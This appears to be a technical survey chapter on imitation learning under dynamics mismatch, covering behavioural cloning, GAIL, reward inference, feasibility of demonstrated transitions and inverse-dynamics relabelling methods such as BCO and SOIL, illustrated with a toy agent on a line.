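# Imitation learning when the learner's dynamics differ from the demonstrator's

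## Why copied actions fail when they have different effects

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task from recordings of another agent doing it. The recorded agent is called the demonstrator, or often the "expert", and the agent in training is called the learner or "imitator". The designer doesn't have to write a reward function, a numerical score for behaviour that is often hard to get right. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) give the example of a car merging onto a freeway. A score for matching the speed of the traffic is easy to write, but it leaves out the distance to the cars in front and behind. The designer then has to add a term for distance and tune it against the term for speed, whereas real drivers in the recordings already balance the two.

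Most imitation methods assume that the same command has the same effect on both agents. As *State Alignment-Based Imitation Learning* (Liu, Ling and colleagues, 2019) explains, this means that demonstrator and learner have the same actions available, and that any action in any state leads to the same next state with the same probability for both. The paper's counterexample is a slow robot that learns to cross a maze from a fast one. The slow robot cannot execute the fast robot's commands, but the recording still shows the route. Even two robots of the same make can respond differently to the same command because of a mechanical fault, a low battery, a slippery floor or a heavier load (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Learning from Observation*).

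### Basic terms and an agent on a line

A state s describes the agent's situation, for example the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. An action a is what the agent does, for example the torques it applies. The dynamics P(s'|s,a) give the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s, and a policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The states, actions and dynamics, together with a reward and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less, form a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. Imitation experiments usually use a simulated task with a known reward, hide that reward from the learner, and then grade the learner by its return.

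The following toy case will serve throughout. An agent stands at position s on a line and moves by the rule

s' = s + g·a, with |a| ≤ 1.

The gain g sets how far a unit of action moves the agent. The demonstrator has g = 1, so when it starts at 0 and takes the action 0.5 twice, it moves to 0.5 and then to 1. The learner has a weaker motor, with g = 0.6, so the same two actions move it only to 0.3 and then to 0.6. It could still reach 1 by taking an action of about 0.83 twice, since each would move it by 0.5 and 0.83 is within the limit.

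In dynamics mismatch, the learner and the demonstrator have different dynamics but the same task. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, keep the rest of the decision process the same and give the example of a car whose gear transmission differs slightly from that of the car in the recordings.

Much of the literature compares agents by how often they visit things. Three quantities recur:

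- ρ(s) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π), the discounted count of visits to state s;
- ρ(s,a) = ρ(s) π(a|s), the same count for state-action pairs;
- ρ(s,s') = Σₐ ρ(s,a) P(s'|s,a), the count for transitions from s to s'.

Some papers multiply each count by 1 − γ so that it sums to one and is a probability distribution. The transition count matters in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) because the goal is for the learner's actions to have the same effect on the environment as the demonstrator's, even if the actions themselves differ.

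On the line, without discounting, the demonstrator visits 0, 0.5 and 1 once each. Its state-action pairs are (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and its transitions run from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. The learner that replays the actions shares the starting state and the first state-action pair with the demonstrator, but no transitions. The dynamics affect all three counts, explicitly in ρ(s,s') and through the probability of being in s at time t in the other two. The same policy therefore produces different distributions under different dynamics.

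### Cloning, reward inference and adversarial imitation

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning, with recorded states as inputs and recorded actions as the correct outputs. Training picks the policy that makes those actions most likely, by maximising the sum of log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs. Behavioural cloning needs no trial runs by the learner, and it is the standard way to train robot policies today. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) observe in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that virtually all state-of-the-art robot policies also use action chunking. The policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation (twenty, in some of their experiments), and the robot executes all or part of it before computing new actions. A chunk is in effect a short replay, so if each step falls short, nothing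 corrects the shortfall until the robot computes new actions. A policy that chooses one action at a time gets a new observation after every step, but this helps only if it produces a useful action in the state it has reached. On the line, the cloned learner reaches 0.3, a position absent from the data. If the policy outputs the nearest recorded action there, 0.5, the learner ends at 0.6, exactly as the replay did.

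Reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, means working out what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Arora and Doshi define it as finding the reward function that best explains the observed behaviour, usually assuming that the demonstrator acts optimally. The learner then finds its own policy for that reward through reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. However, many rewards fit the same recording. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any recording because it makes all behaviour optimal. Methods therefore need another principle to choose among the candidates. A common one, maximum entropy, selects the most random behaviour consistent with the demonstrations. The procedure can also be slow, since many versions solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the candidate reward.

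Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why one should infer a reward at all if the goal is a policy. Their method, GAIL, trains two networks against each other. One is the policy. The other is a discriminator D(s,a), a classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1 and is high when a state-action pair looks like the learner's. The objective is

min over π, max over D: E_learner[log D(s,a)] + E_demonstrator[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π),

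where the first average runs over the learner's pairs and the second over the demonstrator's. H(π) measures the randomness of the policy and λ its weight, which Ho and Ermon set to zero on all but one of their tasks. Training alternates. The learner acts for a while, the discriminator improves at separating the two sets of pairs, and the policy then takes a step that lowers the average of log D, which moves the learner towards pairs that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. For a given policy the best possible discriminator is D = ρ_learner / (ρ_learner + ρ_demonstrator), evaluated at each pair (s,a). Training aims for the point where the two data sets are indistinguishable and this ratio is 0.5 everywhere. (Some later papers, Gangwani and Peng among them, swap the labels, so that a high D marks the demonstrator's data.)

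GAIL works well when the learner and demonstrator have the same dynamics. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70 percent of the demonstrator's performance. On a three-dimensional humanoid, it matched the demonstrator, while behavioural cloning never passed 60 percent.

When the dynamics differ, the learner may be unable to match the state-action distribution that GAIL sets as its target. Ho and Ermon rely on a known result that, under fixed dynamics, every valid ρ(s,a) belongs to exactly one policy. A distribution is valid only if the visits to each state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. The arrivals depend on the dynamics P, so a distribution that is valid for the demonstrator can be impossible for the learner. In the line example, the learner can reproduce the pair (0, 0.5) only by taking the action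 0.5 at 0, which moves it to 0.3, a state the demonstrator never visited. To reach 0.5, it must take the action 0.83 at 0, which the demonstrator never took. A good discriminator can therefore tell the two apart whatever the learner does.

Worse, GAIL's objective scores a learner that replays the demonstrator's actions and fails above one that succeeds with different actions. The replaying learner shares one of its two state-action pairs with the demonstrator. A learner that takes action 0.83 twice and reaches 1 on time shares none, so an exact discriminator separates its data perfectly from the demonstrator's. Real discriminators are neural networks that give similar outputs for similar pairs, which reduces the penalty, but the training signal still favours copying the demonstrator's actions over achieving the same results.

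### Altered gravity and altered bodies

In simulation, Gangwani and Peng trained a walking policy for Ant, a legged robot that is a standard benchmark, under normal gravity. They then ran the same policy at half gravity, and the returns were poor enough that they call direct transfer infeasible. Copying errors cannot explain this result, because no learner was involved. Next they trained learners with GAIL, giving them only the demonstrator's states. Training succeeded when the learner had the demonstrator's gravity and failed when it had half. Discarding the demonstrator's actions is evidently not enough by itself, even when those actions have become useless.

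Copied actions do not always fail completely, however. Liu and colleagues recorded demonstrations from two simulated bodies, the standard Ant and Swimmer, and trained learners with altered bodies to imitate them. They made each body heavier, lighter or "disabled", with a changed length of leg, head or tail. Behavioural cloning failed on two of the six altered bodies, the heavy and the disabled Ant, where the cloned actions led into dangerous states and the agent did not move around at all. On the other four, the agents moved less efficiently but still earned reasonable scores. GAIL seemed the most sensitive of the methods they tried. The harm done by a wrong action depends on what it leads to, and a body that recovers from a weak stride can tolerate considerable mismatch.

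*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies a training environment and a test environment with the same states, actions, costs and horizon but different transitions. Behavioural cloning has strong guarantees when the transitions agree, but because the theory has to cover the bad cases, even a modest change makes those guarantees empty. More data does not restore them. If the demonstrator would visit entirely different states in the two environments, infinitely many recordings from one cannot determine what it would do in the other. For example, a million recordings of the walk from 0 to 0.5 to 1 contain no entry for 0.3. The paper's solution is to let the learner stop when its data no longer support an action, as a car trained on dry roads might pull over in a blizzard. Stopping is prudent, but it does not get the learner to the target.

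### Problems that look similar

Cloned policies can also fail when the learner has the same dynamics as the demonstrator, because errors compound. A small mistake puts the learner in a state slightly outside the data, where it makes a larger mistake and drifts further. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, recount the classic bound for this setting: a policy that errs with probability ε on the demonstrator's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. The problem can be worse with continuous actions. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that for smooth, deterministic policies, execution error can exceed training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the dynamics are unchanged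 and small disturbances die out by themselves. They find that action chunking and richer policy classes can avoid this.

Dynamics mismatch and compounding error are separate problems. If the learner had the demonstrator's exact policy, there would be no first mistake to compound, but the dynamics mismatch would remain, as it did for Ant at half gravity. In practice, each problem makes the other worse, because mismatch pushes the learner into unfamiliar states from the first step.

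DAgger, the classic remedy for compounding error, also helps less here. Ross and colleagues' method lets the learner act, asks the demonstrator what it would have done in the states the learner reached, and adds the answers to the training data. If the learner on the line reaches 0.3 with one step left, the demonstrator answers 0.7, which is correct for g = 1. The learner takes that action and arrives at 0.72, which is better than 0.6 but still short of 1. With extra steps and a new answer at each one, it would close 60 percent of the remaining gap every step. Feedback therefore reduces the error, but the demonstrator still chooses each action for its own dynamics.

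A second related problem is *third-person* imitation, in which the learner watches a demonstration filmed from outside. *Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2017) treats the case in which a teacher achieves the same goal from a different viewpoint and nobody tells the learner which of its own states correspond to the teacher's. The learner must therefore translate between two descriptions of the world. It could do this perfectly, reading the positions 0, 0.5 and 1 from the film, and still not know that it needs an action of 0.83. Dynamics mismatch in the strict sense requires no such translation. Burnwal and colleagues classify demonstrators as "dynamically different" when they share the learner's states, actions and starting conditions and differ only in the transitions. Their survey separately classifies bodies with different joints or limbs, which do not even share a state space. Real cases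 often combine these difficulties.

Finally, the goal might change. Correcting for dynamics assumes that the learner should still aim for the demonstrator's results. If the learner on the line should stop at 0.5, or should save energy where the demonstrator did not, reproducing those results would be a mistake.

### What "without a portable reward" means

One way to handle mismatched dynamics is to infer the demonstrator's reward and let the learner find its own way to earn it. This works only if the inferred reward still leads to the right behavior under the learner's dynamics. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls an inferred reward "disentangled" with respect to the true reward and a set of dynamics if the two rewards have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. Such a reward can be reused for any learner whose dynamics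 are in the set.

A reward can explain a demonstration and still fail the test. In the line example, one candidate gives a reward of 1 for standing at position 1 after the second action, and another gives a reward of 1 each time the agent takes the action 0.5. The recorded behaviour is optimal under both. The learner with g = 0.6 goes to 1 under the first reward, but to 0.6 again under the second. Inferred rewards tend to be partly like the second. *oIRL* (2020) describes them as generally "heavily entangled" with the dynamics and therefore not portable.

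Many methods that correct for mismatch by other means also train on a signal that looks like a reward, but calling it a reward can mislead. In GAIL, for example, the reward for a pair is log(ρ_demonstrator / ρ_learner), in the form that Burnwal and colleagues give. The denominator depends on the learner's current behaviour, so the signal shows how that behaviour should change and is itself altered as soon as the behaviour changes. Ho and Ermon accordingly call the discriminator a "local cost function". If training succeeds completely, the discriminator outputs 0.5 in all cases, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes. The signal is then the same for every pair, so a new learner with different dynamics, trained from scratch on that finished discriminator, would get no guidance from it.

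The two families overlap more than their names suggest. Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from reward inference, and proved that inferring an unrestricted reward and then optimising it yields a policy with exactly the demonstrator's ρ(s,a). But reward inference, when it aims at transfer, keeps the reward so that a learner in new conditions can optimise it, whereas a method without a portable reward computes its signal for one learner under one set of dynamics and has to recompute it when either changes.

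## What the learner can still reproduce of a demonstration

A demonstration records the actions the demonstrator took, the one-step transitions they caused, the states the demonstrator visited and how often, and the final state. A learner with different dynamics may be able to reproduce everything but the actions, or only the final state. What it can reproduce determines what a designer can sensibly train it to match.

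### Feasible transitions and accessible states

A transition is feasible for the learner if one of its own actions can produce it. Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, define this formally. Writing P_L for the learner's dynamics, the transition from s to s' is feasible if some action a of the learner satisfies

- P_L(s'|s,a) = 1, when the dynamics are deterministic;
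- P_L(s'|s,a) > 0, when they involve chance.

A whole demonstration is feasible if every transition in it is.

A state s is accessible if the learner can get there by any sequence of actions, however long. Formally, some policy must give ρ(s) > 0 under P_L. Xue, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, apply this condition to a whole family of environments and call a state "globally accessible" if it holds in all of them. (They also use "accessible from s" for a state one action away, which is feasibility in the sense used here.)

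If both agents start in the same state and every demonstrated transition is feasible for the learner, every demonstrated state is accessible, since the learner can follow the recording step by step. All the states can also be accessible when some transitions are not feasible, because the learner may need several steps where the demonstrator needed one. The learner may be unable to reach the state where a feasible transition starts. For example, a wheeled robot might cross a tabletop as easily as the legged robot in the recording but be unable to climb onto the table. For this reason, Cao and colleagues use a score that measures how closely the learner can follow the demonstration from its starting state. They decided against scoring each recorded transition separately, with the learner placed at the state where that transition begins.

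Feasibility is a weak condition when the dynamics involve chance. Suppose the learner's wheels slip on half of its attempts to move, leaving it where it was. Every demonstrated transition is still feasible, but the learner cannot match the demonstrator's transition frequencies, because its data will contain many transitions from a position to itself and the recording has none.

In practice the learner is not given P_L, so it has to find out what is feasible. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (Price and Boutilier, 2011) describes an early test for this. The learner is given its own reward function and watches a "mentor" to speed up its reinforcement learning. In each state it compares the mentor's observed next states with the results of its own actions, and it rules the mentor's move infeasible only if a statistical test rejects a match for every action. Until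 it has enough samples, it treats the move as feasible. This inflates the state's estimated value, so the learner keeps returning and collects the samples the test needs. Without the test, it can get stuck returning to the same state, looking for an action that doesn't exist.

### Four learners on the line

On the line, the demonstrator moves from 0 to 0.5 to 1 in two steps. Four learners with different dynamics also start at 0.

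With a gain of 0.6, the learner can reproduce both demonstrated transitions by using an action of about 0.83 for each. It can therefore match ρ(s,s') exactly, along with ρ(s), the end state and the demonstrator's pace, but the only distribution it cannot match is ρ(s,a).

With a gain of 0.25, the demonstrated transitions from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 would each take an action of 2, twice the limit, so neither is feasible in one step. With the largest allowed action, the learner moves to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, reaching every demonstrated state but in four steps instead of two. In Price and Boutilier's terms, it is "k-step similar" to the demonstrator with k = 2, because it can duplicate each transition in two steps.

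It is easier for the learner to visit the same states as the demonstrator than to visit them in the same proportions. The demonstrator makes a third of its visits to each of three positions, while the learner with a gain of 0.25 makes a fifth of its visits to each of five. The difference shrinks if the recording continues after the agent arrives. If each agent stays at 1 after reaching it, 98 of the demonstrator's first 100 visits are at 1, compared with 96 of the learner's. The two-visit difference comes from the learner's visits to 0.25 and 0.75. The learner can therefore match ρ(s) approximately if the task allows the extra time.

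*Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2022) describes the same situation in two dimensions. The demonstrator crosses a grid diagonally, but the learner can move only horizontally and vertically. On a five-by-five grid, the learner can visit all five of the demonstrator's cells by passing through four others, but it cannot reproduce the diagonal steps between them.

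This learner can only stay put or move exactly 1/3 in either direction. It can reach only multiples of 1/3, so it can never reach 0.5. It can still reach 1 in three steps, through 1/3 and 2/3. Price and Boutilier call such a detour a "bridge", a short sequence of the learner's own actions that rejoins the mentor's path beyond the infeasible step.

In an example from Xue and colleagues, a car may cross intersections safely at high speed in light traffic, but the state "safe at high speed" is inaccessible in dense traffic. Training on states the learner cannot reach at best wastes computation, according to *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025), and can also worsen behaviour in the states it does reach.

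If a learner with a gain of 2 replays the demonstrator's actions, it reaches 1 after the first and overshoots to 2 after the second. It can reproduce both demonstrated transitions by taking an action of 0.25 twice, so it can match everything that the learner with a gain of 0.6 can. It can also go straight from 0 to 1 with a single action of 0.5. This shortcut is an error under transition matching and state matching, but not under a target that specifies only the end state. Whether the learner should skip state 0.5 depends on why the demonstrator went there.

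### What each looser target loses

Moving from state-action pairs to transitions loses little if the dynamics are unchanged. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, work out the difference exactly. Let KL[p ‖ q] stand for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from q that is zero only when they are equal, and let the subscripts L and D mark the learner and the demonstrator. Then, for shared dynamics,

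KL[ρ_L(s,a) ‖ ρ_D(s,a)] = KL[ρ_L(s,s') ‖ ρ_D(s,s')] + KL[ρ_L(a|s,s') ‖ ρ_D(a|s,s')].

The last term compares the actions that the two agents use for the same transition. It is never negative, so a learner that matches the pairs also matches the transitions. A learner that matches the transitions may still use different actions, but only where several actions have the same effect. In a robotic hand with redundant joints, for example, many combinations of forces produce the same change of pose, and the choice among them matters if the task penalizes effort. On the line, each transition has only one possible action, so the last term is zero and the two targets are equivalent.

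All of this depends on the learner and the demonstrator having the same dynamics. When their dynamics differ, matching the demonstrator's state-action pairs no longer implies matching its state transitions, so the learner with a gain of 0.6 has to choose which to match.

Matching states instead of transitions loses more information about the demonstration. Adding up ρ(s,s') over all next states s' gives ρ(s), so a learner that matches the transitions also matches the states, whatever its dynamics. But a state distribution contains no information about the direction of travel. In an example from Burnwal and colleagues, a demonstrator goes round a circle clockwise and a learner goes round it counterclockwise, yet their state distributions are identical.

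The order of the states can be lost in the same way. The learner with a gain of 2 could jump from 0 to 1 and then step back to 0.5. It would visit each demonstrated state once, as the demonstrator did, but finish at 0.5 instead of 1. Discounting hardly helps, since with γ = 0.99 the count for position 1 is 0.99 for the learner and 0.98 for the demonstrator. A longer recording would reveal the error, because the demonstrator would stay at 1 while the learner stayed at 0.5.

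Liu and colleagues use a repeating motion to show that the demonstrator's pace can also be lost. If the demonstrator completes 100 fast cycles and the learner completes only 10 slow ones in the same time, their state distributions still roughly agree. For example, over 1,000 time steps on a circular track, a fast agent might take 10 steps per lap and a slow one 100. Both spend about 100 time steps in each tenth of the track, because the slow agent passes through a tenth as often but takes ten times as long. A learner can therefore complete a tenth of the cycles and still score almost perfectly. Torabi and colleagues likewise warn that a policy trained only to match the state distribution may fail on cyclic tasks. Liu and colleagues still use this target because it is loose enough to allow for different dynamics, but they combine it with a second training signal based on consecutive states.

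The cyclic example works only if "state" means position. If the state also includes speed, as it does for most simulated robots, the fast and slow agents are never in the same state, so even ρ(s) distinguishes them. But a physically slower learner with a gain of 0.25 cannot move at 0.5 per step, so it cannot reach any state in which the demonstrator was moving. Whether a learner can still reach the demonstrated states therefore depends partly on which variables the designer includes in the state.

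A learner can closely match ρ(s) without visiting every demonstrated state. In the earlier 100-visit example, the learner that moves in steps of 1/3 has 97 visits at 1 and one each at 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Its distribution differs from the demonstrator's by 2 percent of the visits, as does that of the learner with a gain of 0.25. But only the learner with a gain of 0.25 passes through 0.5. If the task is to pick something up there, the learner that moves in steps of 1/3 can't do it.

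A target that specifies only the end state discards the route. In a maze, the route was the most useful part of the recording, and the learner would have to rediscover it by trial and error. Burnwal and colleagues describe a related failure in methods that concentrate reward on the later stages of a task. A robot that should pick up a pen and put it in a box can collect some of that reward by moving to the box without the pen.

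### What each kind of method assumes

Cloning and GAIL match actions or state-action pairs, and assume that the dynamics have not changed. Torabi and colleagues' GAIfO keeps GAIL's training procedure but gives the discriminator transitions instead of pairs. As Burnwal and colleagues point out, this assumes that the learner can make the demonstrator's transitions. If it can't, GAIfO has the same problem as GAIL. The discriminator can always separate the two data sets, so, as Gangwani and colleagues explain, the learner can no longer use its output to work out which behaviour is better. With a gain of 0.25, for instance, neither the learner's best run nor its worst shares a transition with the demonstrator.

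State matching does not require the learner to be able to make each demonstrated transition, but the learner must still be able to reach the demonstrated states. Xue and colleagues argue that most work on state-only imitation makes the stronger assumption that any step possible under one set of dynamics is also possible under the other. They propose a milder condition with two numbers, M and R_s. The learner must be able to complete any one-step transition of the other environment in at most M steps, and R_s limits how much the detour may change the reward. On the line, the demonstrator could have jumped from 0 to 1 in one step. The learner with a gain of 0.25 needs four steps to do the same, so M is 4. The learner with steps of 1/3 can never reach 0.5, so it does not satisfy the condition for any M.

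Some methods use the demonstrated states as a series of goals. Burnwal and colleagues describe two such methods. The first has the learner reach every recorded state in order, taking as many actions as it needs for each. The second lets the learner skip infeasible parts. The first would work for a learner with a gain of 0.25 but fail for one with steps of 1/3, where the second could still succeed. In *Offline Imitation Learning with a Misspecified Simulator*, Jiang, Pang and Yu (2020) assume only that states remain partly aligned locally when the dynamics differ. Their method, as Xue and colleagues describe it, allows extra steps on the way to the next demonstrated state.

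The table lists four grades of mismatch, one for each learner on the line. In the last grade, the learner loses only the demonstrator's actions and gains a shortcut. A learner that cannot reach even the end state falls outside all four grades, and no choice of matching target will let it reach that state.

| Grade of mismatch | Learner on the line | What it can match | Kind of method | What the method assumes |
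|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same transitions, different actions | g = 0.6 | ρ(s,s'), ρ(s), end state | Transition matching | Every demonstrated transition is feasible |
| Same states, more steps | g = 0.25 | All demonstrated states, ρ(s) approximately, end state | State matching, or reaching each state in turn | Every demonstrated state is accessible and the slower pace is acceptable |
| Same end, different states | Steps of exactly 1/3 | End state | Skipping infeasible parts | The skipped states were not essential to the task |
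| Same transitions, plus shortcuts | g = 2 | ρ(s,s'), ρ(s), end state | Transition or state matching | The demonstrator's intermediate states are worth keeping |

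## Finding the learner's own actions with an inverse model

The learner with a gain of 0.6 can make every transition in the recording. It only needs to know which actions produce them, and it can learn this by trying its own actions and observing what each one does. An inverse model trained on that experience takes two states, s and s', and outputs the action that moves the learner from s to s'. Applying the model to each pair of consecutive states in the recording gives the actions the learner needs.

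### Behavioural cloning from observation

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, built a method called BCO on this idea. It has four steps.

1. Explore: before seeing any demonstration, the learner takes random actions and records each triple (s, a, s').
2. Fit the inverse model: training picks the network p(a|s,s') that makes the recorded actions most likely, by maximising the sum of log p(a|s,s') over the triples.
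3. Label: for each pair of consecutive demonstrated states, the network outputs its most likely action.
4. Clone: ordinary behavioural cloning trains a policy on the demonstrated states and the new labels.

On the line, the learner finds through random exploration that an action a moves it by 0.6a, so it fits the inverse model a = (s' − s)/0.6. This model labels both demonstrated transitions with the action 0.83, without using the demonstrator's gain. The cloned policy then outputs 0.83 at positions 0 and 0.5, and the learner reaches 1 on time.

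Because the inverse model describes the learner and not the task, the learner can reuse it for other demonstrations. To make this easier, Torabi and colleagues give the model only the part of the state that concerns the agent. In Reacher, where a simulated arm has to touch a target, the model receives the arm's state but not the target's position.

In the iterated version, BCO(α), the learner runs its cloned policy, refits the inverse model on the resulting transitions, relabels the demonstration and clones again. It repeats these steps until the policy stops improving. The parameter α sets the length of each new run as a fraction of the original exploration.

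The original experiments needed 1,000 random steps to learn the inverse model for balancing a pole, 5,000 for Reacher and 500,000 for Ant. GAIL took at least 40 times as many steps to perform as well as BCO without the loop. BCO matched the demonstrator at balancing the pole and came close to GAIL on Ant, but did worse than the other methods at driving a car up a hill. The learner had the same dynamics as the demonstrator in every task, so the experiments show that BCO can recover missing actions, which is easier than correcting for a mismatch in dynamics.

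Gangwani and Peng later tested BCO(α) with unchanged dynamics and with halved gravity, doubled body density or tripled joint friction. It learned a high-return policy in only two cases, Ant with unchanged dynamics and Ant with doubled density. It failed on the three other bodies even with unchanged dynamics, so mismatch can't fully explain the failures. Gangwani and Peng suspect that the causes are the difficulty of learning a robust inverse model and the compounding errors of cloning.

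Yet an inverse model should often be easier to learn than a policy. Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, give two reasons: the inverse function is often simpler than the demonstrator's policy, and often less random. On the line it is a single division, whatever the task. They also prove that with unlimited unlabelled data and flexible enough networks, labelling and cloning leads to the policy

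π(a|s) = ∫ p(a|s,s') v(s'|s) ds',

where v(s'|s) predicts the demonstrator's next state. In their setting, the inverse model comes from the demonstrator's own data, and a perfect one gives back the demonstrator's policy. Under dynamics mismatch, v still comes from the demonstrator but p(a|s,s') comes from the learner. The formula then describes a different policy, one that aims for the demonstrator's next state with the learner's actions.

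### Using a simulator to supply the next state

The prediction v doesn't have to come from recordings. Christiano, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Transfer from Simulation to Real World through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model*, start from a policy that works in a simulator and want a real robot to do the same. They assume that the simulated sequence of states would also suit the robot, although errors in the simulated friction, mass or contact make the simulated commands wrong. At each moment, the simulator's policy proposes an action, the simulator predicts the resulting observation, and an inverse model of the robot picks the real action that should produce it:

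a_robot = φ(τ, T_sim(τ, π_sim(τ))).

Here τ is the recent history of observations and actions, π_sim is the simulator's policy, T_sim is the simulator's prediction, and φ is the inverse model.

Unlike labelling a recording, this method can handle positions that the recording doesn't include. Suppose a bump leaves the robot at 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the recording has no entry for 0.4. A simulator policy that aims for 1 proposes an action of 0.6, and the simulator predicts position 1. The inverse model converts this predicted position to an action of 1.0, which takes the robot to 1.

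Random motion rarely passes through the states that matter for a task, so Christiano and colleagues collected data by running the half-trained system. They inserted occasional random actions and reset the run when it strayed too far from the simulated one. The resulting data worked much better than data from purely random motion.

They first tested the method between two simulators, changing gravity by up to 20 percent for three walking or hopping bodies and adding noise to the motors. The unadapted policy coped with small changes but failed under large ones, while the adapted policy did well under both. In the gravity tests, the inverse model output only a correction to add to the original action, which tends to work better when the two environments are similar.

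Without motor noise, the one-legged Hopper needed 24,000 samples to reach three quarters of the original policy's reward, and a humanoid needed 16,000. Learning from scratch took about 1 million samples for Hopper and 70 million for the humanoid. This comparison favors the method because it leaves out the samples used to train the original policy, but that training happens in a simulator, where samples are easy to collect. With strong noise, Hopper needed between 47,000 and 121,000 samples. Including recent history in the model's input usually helped, presumably because a lasting disturbance shows up in the last few steps. For the humanoid under strong, constant noise, it reduced the number of samples needed from 155,000 to 54,000.

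On a real Fetch robot, the arm had to swing back and forth while a bungee cord pulled at its middle. Over ten trials, the arm's average distance from the simulated motion was 3.72 percent, compared with 4.49 percent for a standard feedback controller aiming at the same states. That is an improvement of about a sixth, on one task, in how closely the arm followed the simulation. (Grounded action transformation, the subject of a later section, instead fits an inverse model to the simulator.)

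### Training the inverse model alongside reinforcement learning

A robotic hand has too many joints for random exploration to find useful grasps. A good inverse model needs data from a competent policy, but training the policy needs labels from the inverse model. Radosavovic, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *State-Only Imitation Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, train the two together. In each round of their method, SOIL, the policy acts, the inverse model learns from all the triples collected so far, and the model relabels the demonstrations. The policy then takes a step in the direction

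g + λ₀ λ₁ᵏ Σ ∇ log π(a'|s),

where g is the usual reinforcement learning update and the sum runs over the demonstrated states with their predicted actions a'. With λ₁ = 0.99, the weight of the imitation term falls to 37 percent of its initial value by k = 100. Fading it out helped, because the demonstrations began to hold the policy back once it had surpassed them. SOIL therefore needs a task reward, which pure imitation does without.

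The experiments used a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 degrees of freedom and 25 human demonstrations for each of four tasks. With unchanged dynamics, SOIL performed about as well as DAPG, a similar method that uses the recorded actions, and better than reinforcement learning alone.

Radosavovic and colleagues then changed the learner's dynamics in a task of picking up a ball and moving it to a target. They made the hand 16 or 32 times heavier, removed two or three of its fingers, or replaced the ball with another object, such as a cube or a banana. SOIL's learning curves were above DAPG's in every case. Both methods had the reward and the demonstrated states, so DAPG probably did worse because it kept copying actions suited to the original hand. This is better evidence for relabelling under mismatch than the original tests of BCO, although it doesn't show that relabelling would be enough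 without a reward.

*Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) applies the same idea to human videos. It converts them into synthetic videos of a robot hand, then labels those with an inverse model trained on recordings of a person operating the real robot. The inverse model estimated wrist positions less accurately than a separate reconstruction of the hand did, so a geometric calculation corrects the wrist in the labels and leaves the predicted hand joints unchanged.

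### Transitions that no action produces

The learner with a gain of 0.25 cannot move from 0 to 0.5 in one step, so that step has no correct action label. A network trained by regression will still output an action for it, as it does for any input. On the line, the formula gives an action of 2, which the learner cannot take.

In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, Cao and Sadigh (2021) train the inverse model to output the closest available action when no action reaches the next demonstrated state, and they use the resulting error to measure feasibility. They note that an ideal inverse model would output "None" in this case, but that would treat a nearly feasible demonstration the same as one that is far from feasible. The learner starts where the demonstration starts and repeatedly aims for the next demonstrated state. The demonstration's score is based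 on the average distance between the learner's path and the demonstrated one, with an allowance for the inverse model's own errors.

With a gain of 0.25, the learner reaches 0.25 when it should be at 0.5, and 0.5 when it should be at 1, so the average distance over the three states is 0.25. The learner that moves in steps of 1/3 has a lower average distance, 0.17, even though it can never be at exactly 0.5. The score therefore penalises falling behind as well as being unable to reach a state.

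Cao and Sadigh tested the feasibility score on a real robot arm with only three working joints. Almost half of the demonstrations came from the same arm with all seven joints working, and nearly all the rest were poor demonstrations from the three-joint arm. Combining the feasibility score with a score for how well each demonstration performed the task gave better policies than either score alone. Cao and colleagues later replaced the inverse model with a policy trained to follow each demonstration. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) estimates feasibility from the robot's own experience.

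### States that exploration missed

The loop in BCO(α), meant to supply data from more relevant states, can make the labels worse. *Imitating Unknown Policies via Exploration* (Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues, 2020) explains that each round refits the inverse model only on the latest policy's runs. Early policies are bad, so their data can make the model mislabel the demonstration for the next policy. The paper's method mixes data from runs that reached the goal with the original random data, using proportionally more random data when more runs fail. It also samples actions from the predicted probabilities, since always taking the most likely one can leave an agent stepping left and right forever.

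On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator 1, BCO scored 0.88 in a three-by-three maze, −0.11 in a five-by-five maze and −0.42 in a ten-by-ten maze. The revised method scored at least 1 in all three. But it requires information about which runs succeeded, and the tests again used unchanged dynamics.

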